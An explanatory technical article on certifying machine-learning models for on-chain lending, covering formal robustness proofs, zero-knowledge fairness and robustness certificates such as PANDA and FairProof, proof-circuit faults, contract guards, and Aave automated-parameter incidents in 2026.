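The allowances only slightly reduced the share of test images certified on most of Murray's networks. On handwritten digits, the share fell from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, however, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, though measuring part of the rounding error with a more precise run of the network raised it to 32.95%. Each check took a few milliseconds on a laptop. At 16-bit precision, the method certified nothing. It covers only fully connected ReLU networks, so it does not extend to transformers.

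Murray wrote the proofs in Rocq, a program that checks every step, with help from AI systems including Claude Code. A reader therefore needs to trust Rocq, the definitions and a short list of assumed facts about matrices, but not the AI that helped find the proofs. This is a small example of what Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. The program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of Python, also written with AI. Murray audited it and tested it against the verified program's results, but did not prove it correct.

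Alternatively, a verifier can write out its proof for a much simpler program to check. For the borrower's square, the proof would contain the earlier split on the sign of $c+v-1$ and the formula for the score on each side. The checker confirms that the two cases cover all inputs, that each formula matches the network in its case, and that neither formula goes below 0.15 in the square. It doesn't rely on how the verifier chose the split, so a bug in the search can slow the process but can't make the checker accept a false proof. The checker can also subtract the rounding allowance, which at $S=100$ leaves a guaranteed score of 0.12.

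A contract could check a proof of this length itself. A harder property may need a million cases, which would make the file at least a million lines long. An auditor's computer can check such a file, but doing so on-chain would cost far too much gas.

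## Proving a property of a model that stays hidden

A program that checks a certificate by repeating its arithmetic has to read the model's weights, and many owners refuse to publish them. Weights are expensive to produce, they can leak information about the people in the training data, and anyone who has them can search for inputs that fool the model. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner prove a property of the weights without revealing them. The user then has to be sure that the proof is about the same model that made the decision.

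### Linking the certificate to the decision

Suppose a lender keeps its weights $W$ secret and publishes a commitment $C$ to them. A borrower who receives the decision $y$ on the input $x$ needs three statements to hold for the same $W$:

$$C = \mathrm{Commit}(W, r), \qquad W \text{ satisfies the specification}, \qquad f_W(x) = y$$

Here $r$ is the commitment's secret random number. If both proofs refer to $C$, the certified model made the decision. If any link is missing, a dishonest lender has an easy way to cheat:

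| Missing link | What the lender can do |
|---|---|
| A shared commitment | Prove that model A is fair and that model B made the decision, with both proofs valid |
| The certificate | Use one bad model for everyone and prove that it ran correctly |
| The proof of inference | Certify model A and send borrowers answers from model B |

The commitment also has to cover everything else that affects the decision, such as the approval threshold and the code that scales the inputs. If it doesn't cover the threshold, the lender can change who gets a loan without changing the certified weights.

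A local certificate covers only inputs near a stated point, so the contract must also confirm that the borrower's input lies inside the certified region. Zhong and colleagues warn that an owner could present certificates selectively, for instance by publishing only the ones that succeeded. A contract can prevent this by requiring a certificate centred on each borrower's input.

### How PANDA proves robustness

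PANDA, which Zhong and colleagues released in August 2026, proves that a hidden network is locally robust. The owner runs CROWN, the linear-bound method, outside the cryptographic proof and then proves that the resulting bounds are valid. This saves work because checking a bound takes a few comparisons, while finding a good one can take a search.

For the borrower with collateral 0.6 and volatility 0.4, at radius 0.1, the procedure would go like this:

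1. The lender and the verifier agree on the borrower's inputs, the radius, the layer sizes and the claim that the score is at least 0 throughout the square. All of this is public.
2. The lender runs an integer version of CROWN and records every intermediate result. The record includes the range of the second unit's input, −0.2 to 0.2, and the line $0.5z + 0.1$ that bounds its ReLU from above.
3. The lender commits to the weights and to the whole record.
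4. The lender proves that each entry in the record follows from the weights and the earlier entries.
5. The lender proves that the final bound, 0.05, is at least 0, without revealing it.

Step 4 needs different techniques for different operations. Most of CROWN is matrix multiplication and addition, for which cryptographers have fast specialised proofs. Comparisons are harder because the underlying mathematics has only addition and multiplication. PANDA handles them with lookup arguments, which prove that every number in a hidden list appears in a public table. To show that a number is not negative, the owner proves that it appears in a table running from 0 to the largest value allowed. The owner similarly uses a table of pairs $(x, \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ to prove that they applied ReLU correctly.

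The line above a ReLU is easy to check. The line $0.5z + 0.1$ equals the ReLU at both ends of the interval, with a value of 0 at −0.2 and 0.2 at 0.2. Since a ReLU only bends upwards, the line can't pass below it in between. The line below a ReLU goes through the origin with a slope of 0 or 1, and the owner proves that the hidden slope $a$ satisfies $a(a-1)=0$. A lookup argument can also allow any slope from 0 to 1. The lender would need this at radius 0.12, where slopes of 0 and 1 on the first unit both fail but a slope of 0.5 certifies the decision.

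### Checking a curve at four points

Some networks use a smooth S-shaped function such as tanh in place of ReLU. The curve bends upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right, so a line joining its values at the two ends of an input range can cross the curve in between. For inputs from −1.5 to 1.5, that line has a slope of about 0.60. At an input of 0.74, the line is at 0.45 and tanh is at 0.63, so the line is not an upper bound.

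Let $h(z) = az + b$ be a proposed upper line on the range from $l$ to $u$, and let $g(z) = h(z) - \tanh(z)$ be the gap between the line and the curve. The gap is smallest either at an end of the range or at a point where the curve has the same slope as the line. An S-shaped curve has a given slope at no more than two points, $z_1 \le 0 \le z_2$. The line is therefore valid if the gap is at least 0 at both ends and at each of $z_1$ and $z_2$ that lies inside the range.

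Revealing whether those points lie inside the range would leak information about $l$ and $u$, which depend on the secret weights. PANDA therefore tests the same four conditions every time:

$$g(l) \ge 0, \quad g(u) \ge 0, \quad g(z_1) \ge 0, \quad (u - z_2)\,g(z_2) \ge 0$$

When $z_2$ is below $u$, the factor $u - z_2$ is positive, so the gap at $z_2$ must be at least 0. When $z_2$ is above $u$, the last condition lets the line fall below the curve there, which is harmless because $z_2$ is outside the range. For example, on the range from −1.5 to 0.2, the line through the ends has $z_2 \approx 0.68$. The gap there is −0.08 and $u - z_2$ is −0.48, so their product is positive and the line passes. The bad line on the range from −1.5 to 1.5 fails because its $z_2$ of 0.74 is inside the range and the product is about −0.14.

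Zhong and colleagues prove that any line meeting these conditions is a valid upper bound, and that CROWN's lines always meet them. A mirrored version of the test checks lower bounds.

### PANDA's results and the rounding gap

All of these timings come from a single processor core:

| Network | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical sentence classifier, 128 units per hidden layer | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
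| Lunar lander controller, 64 units per hidden layer | 37 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB |
| Digit classifier, 2.9 million weights, ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| The same size, sigmoid | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB |
| The same size, tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

CROWN alone takes under half a second on the largest networks, so keeping the model secret makes the owner's computation take several hundred times as long. Proofs for small networks are not much faster. Lookup arguments took about 97% of the proving time on digit classifiers with 20 units per hidden layer, and even the simplest of these networks took 23 seconds. A scoring model small enough to run in a contract would probably take about as long.

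PANDA certified every property that CROWN certified, but CROWN often fails to certify a property. Out of 100 properties for each of two sentence classifiers, CROWN certified 54 for the medical classifier and only 3 for the one that detects robots. Some of the uncertified properties must be false, and proving the rest may require splitting them into cases, which PANDA does not do. If each case needed its own 226-second proof, a thousand cases would take about 63 hours on one core.

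The tested program also left out the zero-knowledge versions of its building blocks. Zhong and colleagues say nobody should use it to protect a confidential model, though they expect the missing parts to slow proving by only a small constant factor. Even a finished version would reveal the number and size of the layers, unless the owner padded the network with dummy units.

Rounding is a more serious limit. PANDA works with integers and rounds down whenever it changes scale. Rounding down is cautious for a lower bound, but it can push an upper bound below a value the network actually reaches, as when 0.357 becomes 0.35. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their proof establishes only that the integer constraints hold. They haven't shown that this implies robustness, even for the integer version of the network. In their tests, PANDA's bounds differed from CROWN's by at most 6.3% on average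 at 14-bit precision, and by 12.6% in a single test at 8 bits. These results suggest false certificates would be rare on ordinary networks, but an owner who chose the weights to exploit rounding might still obtain one.

Azkaban, another 2026 system, aims to close this gap. It starts from a different verifier, DeepZono, which writes each quantity as a central value plus uncertain terms that several quantities can share. The borrower's collateral becomes $0.6 + 0.1e_1$ and the volatility $0.4 + 0.1e_2$, where each $e_i$ lies between −1 and 1. An extra term $e_3$ covers the error from replacing the second ReLU with a line. The score is then

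$$0.30 + 0.05e_1 - 0.15e_2 - 0.05e_3$$

which is at least 0.05, the same bound that CROWN gives. According to Zhong and colleagues, Azkaban also analyses the possible rounding errors, so that its certificates provably survive the move to integers. They report that PANDA proves faster and produces much smaller proofs, although this is a comparison by a competing team. For a contract that will pay out on the result, Azkaban's stronger statement is probably worth some extra time, because PANDA's proof leaves open the thing the lender needs to know.

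Both systems assume that the borrower's input is public. SecureCROWN, also from 2026, hides the input as well by having the two parties compute the bounds jointly. Zhong and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check the result and that SecureCROWN assumes the server follows the protocol, so it does not suit a contract dealing with an untrusted lender.

### Individual fairness for one applicant

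*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proves individual fairness for one applicant at a time. The certificate is a distance $\varepsilon$, meant to guarantee the same decision for every value of the protected attribute as long as the applicant's other inputs change by a straight-line distance of no more than $\varepsilon$. The method doesn't use a dataset, but somebody has to choose how to measure the distance between two people.

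The system sets the protected attribute to each possible value in turn, measures how far the applicant is from the nearest change of decision, and reports the smallest of these distances as a certificate. A ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions and is linear on each one. To find each distance, the system starts in the applicant's region, crosses the nearest side first, and stops when the nearest side lies on the boundary between approval and refusal. The model's owner proves that this search visited the right regions in the right order, and that the applicant's decision was computed with the same committed weights. The applicant gets the certificate and the proof of inference together.

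On the German credit data, a proof took about 1.2 minutes on average and was 43.5 KB. The tested networks had at most ten hidden units, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. Zhong and colleagues rebuilt an unreleased part of the system and tried it on a digit classifier with 20 units per hidden layer. Four of five attempts ran for over an hour without finishing, and the other ran out of memory at 512 GiB.

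The main algorithm, as printed, also seems to lack a necessary check that the decision is the same for each value of the attribute. It compares only distances. The lending model with a penalty of 0.1 for group 1 accepts an applicant with full collateral and volatility 0.55 if the applicant is in group 0, but refuses the same applicant in group 1. The nearest refusal in group 0 is at volatility 0.575, and the nearest approval in group 1 is at 0.525. Both distances are 0.025, so the algorithm would report fairness within 0.025 even though changing the group reverses the decision. The software may include the missing check, but if it doesn't, a valid proof would support a false claim of fairness.

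### Group fairness from published averages

FairZK, the system of Zhang and colleagues, tries to limit the difference between groups without running the model on anybody. It needs the weights and two kinds of aggregate statistic. One is the difference $\delta_i$ between the two groups' averages for each feature $i$. The other is $\Delta_i$, the furthest that anyone's value lies from the average of their own group. These might come from a census, or from a private dataset whose owner proves the statistics in zero knowledge. For a logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through the sigmoid function, the fairness score is

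$$0.25\,\Big|\sum_i w_i \delta_i\Big| + 0.5 \sum_i |w_i|\,\Delta_i$$

Suppose a lender gives collateral a weight of 2 and volatility a weight of −3. Group 0 averages 0.1 more collateral and 0.05 less volatility than group 1, and individuals differ from their group's average by up to 0.4 on each feature. The first term is $0.25 \times 0.35 = 0.0875$ and the second is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, so the score is 1.0875. The gap between two approval rates cannot exceed 1, so this score does not rule out any possible gap.

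The same happens in the published results, where every score that Zhang and colleagues list is above 1. The lowest is 1.17, for a model with a measured gap of 0.048, and the neural networks score between about 10 and 2,022. They accept that the bounds are loose and suggest using the scores to compare models of the same design. Even then, the scores don't always reflect how much the measured gap differs. Between two networks trained on the Adult income data, the measured gap fell from 0.095 to 0.007, but the score fell only from 57.0 to 54.8.

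Another difficulty is that the score is based on the difference between the groups' average outputs, where each output is a number between 0 and 1. Even a tight bound on that difference would not limit the gap in approval rates. If the lender approves everyone above 0.5, and everyone in group 0 gets 0.51 while everyone in group 1 gets 0.49, the averages differ by 0.02 but the approval rates differ by 1.

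The system takes only 343 seconds on a laptop to produce a proof for a model with 47 million weights, because it never has to prove an inference. The proof shows that the owner calculated the score correctly, but so far that score has been too weak to serve as a fairness guarantee.

### Group fairness over real decisions

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) measures group fairness on the decisions customers actually receive. The owner first commits to a model and proves that its approval gap on a calibration dataset is below a limit. The owner may choose that dataset, so this step alone gives little assurance.

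Each customer then sends a signed query and gets back a signed answer. The customer also sends the auditor a hash of the query, the answer and the random numbers used. The hash reveals nothing by itself but prevents the owner from altering the record. This exchange takes about a quarter of a second. Afterwards, the owner proves that the gap over all recorded decisions is below the limit. The auditor picks $\nu$ decisions at random from each group, and the owner proves that these match the customers' hashes and came from the committed model.

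To move the gap by $\varepsilon$, a cheating owner has to change at least one group's approval rate by $\varepsilon/2$, and so has to falsify at least that share of the group's records. The chance of escaping detection is therefore at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}$$

With 3,800 checks per group, or 7,600 in total, an owner who shifts the gap by 0.01 has about a five-in-a-billion chance of going undetected. For a shift of 0.0025, the chance is 0.9%. The number of checks does not have to grow with the number of customers.

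The audit of a logistic regression model took about 83 minutes on a laptop. For a network with 42.5 million weights, Franzese and colleagues estimated 9.7 seconds per customer query from another system's timings, but did not run the full audit.

The method makes approval rates more equal by giving each group its own threshold. Two applicants who differ only in group can therefore get different decisions, which violates individual fairness. The same model could pass this audit and fail a correct version of FairProof's test.

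Franzese and colleagues also assume that customers report their attributes truthfully, that nobody invents customers, and that the owner, the auditor and the customers do not collude. These assumptions are reasonable for a bank that checks identities. On a public blockchain, a lender could shrink the measured gap by opening its own wallets and approving them all, and the proof would still be valid.

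### Testing on data the owner has not seen

In 2026, researchers showed that a model can pass a cryptographically sound audit with over 99% accuracy on data known beforehand, yet score below 30% on fresh data. The proof is still correct, because the committed model does give the right answers on the audit data. However, an owner who knows the test cases can train the model to memorise them and behave in any way on everything else.

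Fairness audits have the same weakness if the owner can train on the audit cases, and proofs about training have a similar one. The 2023 system Confidential-PROFITT proves that the owner trained a decision tree with a fairness-aware method, but Franzese and colleagues point out that the owner could choose a dataset on which any model would look fair.

The remedy is to fix the model before anyone chooses the test cases:

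1. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights, thresholds and input processing. A blockchain is useful here because it records the order of events.
2. An independent party commits to a large pool of test data that the owner has never seen. This stops the auditor from swapping records later to help or harm the owner.
3. A public source of randomness, which nobody could predict when the two commitments were made, selects the test cases from the pool.
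4. The owner proves the result on every selected case, with no option to drop any.
5. The auditor adds the sampling margin to the measured result and retires the cases the owner has seen.

Testing many models and publishing only the best one weakens the sampling bound. The contract should therefore record every attempt, including failures, and the auditor should widen the margin to account for them. The owner should also have to name one commitment in advance, because otherwise they could register many models and reveal only the best.

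Test data can stay useful for longer if it is hidden. In the version of FairZK that uses a private dataset, the model's owner sees only the aggregate statistics, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the same data can therefore be used to test several models. This protection gradually weakens, though, because developers learn a little more about the data from each published result.

OATH's final audit avoids the problem in a different way, because customers supply the test cases after the owner has committed to the model. Properties that cover every input in a region also avoid it, since there is no sample to memorise. For example, a proof that more volatility never raises the score is just as good even if the owner knew in advance that the auditor would ask for it.

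### Faults in the proof circuit

Before anyone can prove a statement in zero knowledge, an engineer must translate it into a system of equations called a circuit. The owner supplies hidden values and proves that they satisfy the equations. If the engineer leaves out an equation, the owner can supply false values and still produce a valid proof without breaking any cryptography.

Division gives a simple example. A circuit cannot round directly, so PANDA has the owner supply the quotient $q$ and the remainder $r$. To divide −5,000 by 100, the owner proves that

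$$-5000 = 100q + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 100$$

The only solution is $q = -50$ and $r = 0$, which represents a score of −0.50 at a scale of 100. If the engineer forgets the limits on $r$, the owner can choose $q = 10$ and $r = -6000$. The equation still holds, but the score is now 0.10, so the contract approves the loan.

FairZK had to deal with a subtler version of this problem. Its score depends on how far each layer can stretch its input, which the owner calculates from a list of numbers called eigenvalues. If the true eigenvalues are 9 and 1, the stretch is the square root of the largest, which is 3. A dishonest owner could list 1 twice to make the stretch appear to be 1, because each entry passes the eigenvalue test on its own. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by also requiring the directions that belong to the eigenvalues to be at right angles to one another, up to a small rounding error,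 so the owner can't use the same direction twice.

Such mistakes are common. In 2024, Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues studied 141 vulnerabilities in proof systems of this general type and found that missing constraints caused most of those in circuits. The program that checks the proof can also be flawed. If it verifies only the pieces it receives, an owner can leave out the piece that would fail. PANDA's verifier works out the full list of required pieces from the public information and rejects any proof with missing or extra pieces.

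A solver can find many missing constraints automatically. The engineer puts two copies of the circuit into one problem, gives them the same inputs, and has the solver search for different outputs. If it proves that there are none, the inputs determine the outputs, and the owner cannot substitute others. The test needs adapting for steps where the owner has a legitimate choice, such as the slope of a line below a ReLU. It also does not check whether the circuit expresses the right property, so someone still has to compare the equations with the specification.

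Hidden weights make circuit faults harder to notice, because only the owner can run a second verifier on the model and compare the results. To everyone else, a false certificate looks just like a true one. A lender should at least publish the circuit and the checking program, which reveal nothing about the weights beyond the network's design.

### Fitting the proof into a contract

Under rules that took effect in 2025, Ethereum charges 40 gas per non-zero byte for transactions that are mostly data, and limits each transaction to about 16.8 million gas. A transaction can therefore carry at most about 420 KB of proof, before counting any gas used to check it.

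| Proof | Size | Gas for the data alone | Equivalent number of transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof, German credit | 43.5 KB | 1.7 million | 83 |
| FairZK, logistic regression | up to 1.6 MB | 64 million | 3,000 |
| PANDA, medical sentence classifier | 3 MB | 120 million | 5,700 |
| PANDA, largest ReLU network | 17 MB | 680 million | 32,000 |
| PANDA, largest tanh network | 32 MB | 1.28 billion | 61,000 |

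Only the first would fit, and it covers a network with at most ten hidden units. Validators also could not keep up with the computation, because verifying PANDA's largest proofs takes 10 to 14 seconds and Ethereum adds a new block every 12 seconds.

Proof compression can reduce both the size of a proof and the time needed to check it. The owner produces the large proof, runs its verifier privately, and then uses a second proof system to prove possession of a proof about commitment $C$ that this verifier accepts. Some systems produce proofs of a few hundred bytes, which a contract can check for roughly 200,000 to 300,000 gas, or as much as 10 to 14 transfers use. The second proof can also cover the inference, so that one short check by the contract can confirm that the certified model made the decision.

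This adds to the owner's proving time, because every step of the large verifier has to become part of another circuit. That second circuit can also have missing constraints. Many of the smallest proofs depend on a one-off setup that uses a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs. Projects usually have many people contribute to the setup, which makes it secure if at least one of them destroys their share. Solberg's unfinished compression of Sable's proofs shows that the engineering takes effort, and Zhong and colleagues do not report a compressed version of PANDA.

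A dispute period is a cheaper option. The owner publishes the large proof off-chain, and anyone who finds it invalid can challenge it. Challengers need only the proof, so this works for secret models, unlike disputes over inference. Someone must keep the proof available until the period ends.

OATH fits none of these arrangements directly. The owner and the auditor exchange messages, and the auditor relies on secret keys to detect cheating. A contract cannot hold secret keys, and a recording of the exchange would not convince anybody else. The auditor could sign a statement for the contract to check, but then the contract's users would have to trust the auditor.

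Properties of the whole model are easier to handle than properties of one decision because they need to be proved only once. If a lender proves that its score never rises with volatility, the contract can check that proof and store the result next to the commitment. Later decisions then need only a proof of inference. PANDA's and FairProof's certificates cover the area around one input, so the owner has to produce a new one for each borrower.

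### When the owner updates the model

A certificate does not carry over to new weights, so a contract can keep a list of commitments with their certified properties and accept decisions only from models on the list. The lender can prepare the next certificate while the old model is running, then switch models in one transaction. Recording the commitment with each loan lets an auditor see later which version approved it.

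The work of recertifying a model varies widely between systems. FairZK would take about 343 seconds for its largest model. PANDA takes up to six minutes per input, so certifying 1,000 reference borrowers on the largest networks would take a lender 60 to 95 hours of processor time, though the work could be spread over many cores. FairProof has to map the new network's pieces from scratch.

A small update may not require a full new proof of robustness. Suppose the lender lowers the constant in the lending model from 0.15 to 0.12. Every score falls by 0.03, so the borrower's guaranteed score of 0.05 becomes 0.02 and the decision is still certified. In general, if the lender proves that the two committed versions never differ by more than $d$ on the certified region, every certificate with a margin above $d$ still holds for the new version. For a larger network, proving a useful value of $d$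 could be as hard as certifying that version directly.

Group fairness does not carry over so easily. After the same change, the lender refuses everyone who used to score between 0 and 0.03. If 10% of group 1 fall in that range but only 1% of group 0, the approval gap can grow by nine percentage points, even though no score moved by more than 0.03. The lender therefore has to measure fairness again with new test cases, because it has already seen the old ones. A lender that retrains every week and tests 10,000 people from each group would use more than a million test cases a year, so the supply of independent data may limit how often it can update the model.

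## Limiting what the contract lets the model do

A lender can avoid recertifying every model update by using a contract guard, which is ordinary contract code that limits what the model's output can cause. A proof that the guard works covers every possible output, so it applies to models of any size and stays valid if the owner replaces the model or an attacker takes control of it.

### Proving that a clamp holds

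The simplest guard is a clamp, which replaces any number outside a permitted range with the nearest end of the range. For an output $y$ and limits $L \le U$, it computes

$$\mathrm{clamp}(y) = \min(\max(y, L),\ U)$$

The clamp takes the larger of $y$ and $L$, which is at least $L$, and returns the smaller of that number and $U$. Both numbers are at least $L$, so the result is too. The result also cannot exceed $U$, so it lies between $L$ and $U$ for every possible $y$.

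The proof holds only if $L \le U$. If an administrator sets $L$ to 0.8 and $U$ to 0.7 by mistake, the clamp returns 0.7 every time, which is below the intended minimum. The engineer also has to show that no other function in the contract can change the value without going through the clamp. This means checking each public function in turn, as in the proof about token balances.

Even a correct clamp can return the wrong setting if the code misreads the model's output. If the code reads the signed integer −1 as an unsigned one, it becomes the largest number Ethereum can store. The clamp then returns $U$, the highest setting, when it should have returned the lowest.

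A contract can also reject an out-of-range output and keep the old value. This avoids acting on an output that is probably a mistake, whereas clamping would still move the value as far as the rules allow.

### A limit on borrowing

Suppose a model decides how much a lender's customers may borrow per dollar of collateral. The ratio starts at 0.75. The contract accepts one update a day, lets the ratio rise by at most 0.005 each time, and never lets it exceed 0.80. If $p_n$ is the ratio after $n$ updates and $y_n$ is the model's next output, then

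$$p_{n+1} = \min\big(\max(y_n, 0),\ p_n + 0.005,\ 0.80\big)$$

The smallest of three numbers cannot exceed any of them, so the ratio never exceeds 0.80. Each update adds at most 0.005, so by induction $p_n \le 0.75 + 0.005n$. If the model always outputs the maximum, the ratio reaches 0.80 in ten days and stays there.

Now suppose customers have deposited $100 million of collateral and borrowed as much as they can. At a ratio of 0.80 they owe $80 million. If the collateral loses 22% of its value before the lender can sell it, it is worth $78 million and the lender is $2 million short. At 0.75 they would owe only $75 million, and the same fall would leave no shortfall. These figures ignore the cost of selling. In general, for collateral $C$, ratio $p$ and a fall of $d$, the shortfall is

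$$C \times \max\big(0,\ p - (1-d)\big)$$

The lender lost money even though the guard worked as the engineer proved. The proof covers the limit but not the decision to set it at 0.80. The formula can help the lender choose a limit. A limit of 0.78 leaves no shortfall if the price falls by up to 22%, and a limit of 0.50 leaves none if it falls by up to half. The lender then has a proof of solvency that assumes a maximum price fall but nothing about the model.

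This guard limits only increases in the ratio. If the same ratio also determined when a loan could be liquidated, meaning its collateral is forcibly sold to repay it, a model that output 0 would expose every borrower to liquidation. Many lending protocols therefore keep a separate liquidation threshold and limit its changes in both directions. The contract can then let the model cut the ratio for new loans immediately without affecting existing ones.

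### Other kinds of guard

| Guard | What an engineer can prove | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp | The value always lies between $L$ and $U$ | The model picks the worst value in the range |
| Rate limit | After $n$ changes, the value has moved by at most $n$ steps | Many small steps add up |
| Spending cap | Payments in each period never exceed the cap | The model wastes the full amount every period |
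| Allow-list | Money reaches only listed recipients, or the model changes only listed assets | A listed exchange gives a bad price |
| Delay | No action takes effect until a stated time after its announcement | Nobody is watching |
| Fallback | The contract follows a stated rule if the output is missing, late or invalid | The fallback value is out of date |

The exact wording of a limit matters. If a wallet has a cap of $100 a day that resets at midnight, an agent can spend $100 just before midnight and $100 just after. The contract guarantees "at most $100 per calendar day" but not "at most $100 in any 24 hours".

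People also use "delay" for two different rules. A minimum delay between updates slows down a series of changes, but the first takes effect immediately. A timelock holds each change for a set period before it takes effect, so someone can cancel it.

*Risk Stewards*, a proposal for the lending protocol Venus, combines the two. It recommends letting the ratio that limits borrowing change by up to 5% of its current value, at most once every 48 hours, and giving reviewers six hours to inspect each change. It warns that a cut of two percentage points in a large market can push heavily indebted borrowers into liquidation. At a ratio of 0.75, the step limit allows a cut of 3.75 points, so borrowers depend on the reviewers to stop harmful changes within that limit. *Risk Stewards* still argues that a much smaller step would make the system unusable for some assets.

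### Harm without breaking a limit

A model can do damage while staying within every limit. It might set the highest permitted ratio for the token most likely to collapse, or raise the ratio slightly every day until the lender has no margin left.

False input data can do more harm than a bad choice of ratio. If an oracle reports that collateral is worth $100 million when it is worth $50 million, a contract with a ratio of 0.80 will lend up to $80 million. Lending the full amount would stay within the contract's limit but exceed the collateral's real value by $30 million.

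Limits on separate contracts may not limit the total. An agent with ten wallets, each capped at $100 a day, can spend $1,000 a day. Borrowers can also use each loan to buy more collateral and borrow against that. With $100 of their own money and a loan-to-value ratio of 0.75, they can build up to $300 of debt this way. At 0.80 they can reach $400, so a small rise in the ratio increases the maximum debt by a third. If prices fall, lenders have much more collateral to sell at once, which can push prices down further.

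Administrators can usually change the limits, and a proof about the old limits does not cover the new ones. Some contracts fix a limit in their code. For example, the documentation of GHO, a dollar-pegged token issued through the lending protocol Aave, describes a contract that requires at least five days between changes to the same setting. Nobody can edit that minimum, but an administrator may be able to give the same powers to a new contract with a shorter delay.

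A guard can also cause harm by blocking a necessary change. Suppose a contract lets the recorded price of a token fall by at most 5% a day, to protect borrowers from false readings. If the true price drops from $100 to $70 in a day, the contract records $95 and lends up to 80% of that, or $76. Someone can buy the token for $70, borrow $76 against it and never repay.

### Automated settings at Aave

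Aave has one of the best-documented sets of guards in use. Its token holders used to vote on most changes to its lending settings, but have gradually let outside risk managers make small changes directly. BGD Labs' *[ARFC]. Aave Generalized Risk Stewards (AGRS) activation* lists the initial limits for the risk manager Chaos Labs, with a minimum of three days between changes to the same setting. These are some of them, with the largest rise that ten consecutive steps would allow:

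| Setting | Largest change per step | Largest rise in ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on total deposits and loans | 100% of the current value | 1,024 times the starting value |
| Debt ceiling | 20% of the current value | about 6.2 times the starting value |
| Loan-to-value ratio, the limit on borrowing | 0.25 percentage points | 2.5 points |
| Liquidation threshold | 0.25 percentage points | 2.5 points |
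| Slope 2, which raises interest when little money is left to lend | 5 percentage points | 50 points |

Percentage limits compound, so a rule that lets a setting at most double at each step can allow a thousandfold increase in ten steps, which take 27 days from the first to the last. An absolute ceiling prevents this. According to Aave, the managers of GHO may change its borrowing rate by up to 5 percentage points every two days but never set it above 25%. This guard has the same form as the one in the borrowing example. The managers could raise the rate from 5% to the ceiling in four changes over six days.

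BGD Labs left out a timelock, arguing that the system should be resilient enough without one. Instead, its staff reviewed Chaos Labs' manual changes during the first months.

A separate pilot let a program set interest rates on one market automatically. In November 2025, token holders backed a more general design, set out in Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents*. A program outside the blockchain recommends a value, and a shared contract checks that enough time has passed since the last change. A small contract for that setting then checks the value, often with a module that tests whether it is in range, and applies it. Each small contract has only the permissions it needs, which limits the damage if one is faulty. Aave's governance can reject updates or withdraw the permissions.

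The design can also include allow-lists. In *Caps AGRS activation on Base/Avalanche*, a contract allows automated changes to deposit and loan limits only for listed assets.

*February 2026* (2026), a monthly report to Aave's community, counts 179 updates made through these systems by one type of automated program and 34 by another. The published methods are written formulas, and nothing suggests that the programs were trained networks. The guards would work the same way for a network, though, because they do not depend on how a program computes its value.

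### A floor that no contract enforced

In February 2026, withdrawals left Aave's main market for WETH, a token that represents ether, with almost no WETH to lend. Aave raises interest rates during such shortages to encourage borrowers to repay. How steeply rates rise depends on a parameter called Slope 2, which an automated program had recently taken over setting.

The published design promised that Slope 2 would grow while the shortage lasted:

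$$s_{t+1} = s_t\, e^{k\phi_t \Delta t}, \qquad \phi_t = \max\left(0,\ \frac{u_t - u_k}{1-u_k}\right)$$

Here $s_t$ is Slope 2, $u_t$ is the share of deposits out on loan, $u_k$ is the share above which the steeper rates apply, $k$ sets the speed of growth, and $\Delta t$ is the time between updates. The design was also meant to enforce upper and lower bounds mechanically.

*Retro* (2026), by LlamaRisk, a risk-analysis group partly funded by Aave, compared these promises with the blockchain's records. It found that the program first responded to the shortage by cutting Slope 2 from the published minimum of 8% to 6.5%. In a second shortage a week later, borrowers had 99.85% of deposits on loan, and Slope 2 stayed at 6.73% for 43 hours. The interest rate could therefore reach at most 9.18%, compared with 22.45% under the old fixed setting.

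Chaos Labs replied that the 8% was a starting value its staff could adjust, and that the contracts had never enforced it as a minimum. It said the cut was deliberate, because higher rates could have led many borrowers to close their positions at once. It also pointed out that the shortage left Aave with no unpaid debt. That is some evidence for its judgement, but it does not show how the published design would have performed.

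The limit on changes, 4 percentage points every eight hours, cannot explain the 43-hour gap, although LlamaRisk suspected that it had slowed the response. Four updates over 24 hours could have raised Slope 2 from 6.73% to above 20%. The program did not make all the changes the limit allowed, and a guard that only restricts changes cannot force a program to make one.

### A permitted update that caused liquidations

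The following month, an automated update that met Aave's size limit triggered about $26 million of liquidations. The update concerned wstETH, a token that gradually gains value against another token, stETH, as it collects rewards. To stop attackers from inflating this exchange rate, Aave caps it at

$$\text{cap} = \text{reference rate} + \text{allowance for growth since the reference date}$$

According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026), the program tried to set the reference date to seven days earlier and the reference rate to 1.2282, the true rate on that date. The contract allowed the stored rate of 1.1572 to rise by at most 3% every three days, so it rose only to 1.1919. The date had no such limit and changed in full. Seven days of growth on the lower rate gave a cap of about 1.1939, below the true rate of about 1.228. If both values had changed as intended, the cap would have been about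 1.230 and would have had no effect.

Aave therefore undervalued wstETH by about 2.85%, which exposed borrowers with less margin than that to liquidation. Liquidators sold 10,938 wstETH belonging to 34 accounts and gained about 499 ETH. The wrong price lasted more than four hours and cost borrowers about $1.03 million, according to a proposal published by Goverland (2026). Aave itself had no unpaid debt. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports a plan to compensate borrowers with 141.5 ETH recovered after the incident and up to 345 ETH from Aave's treasury.

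Two guards together caused the loss. The cap protects lenders from an inflated price, and the 3% rule prevents sudden changes to the cap. Each worked as written, but the rate and the date had to match, and after the update they didn't. If the contract had rejected the whole update, it would have kept the old rate and date, which still matched.

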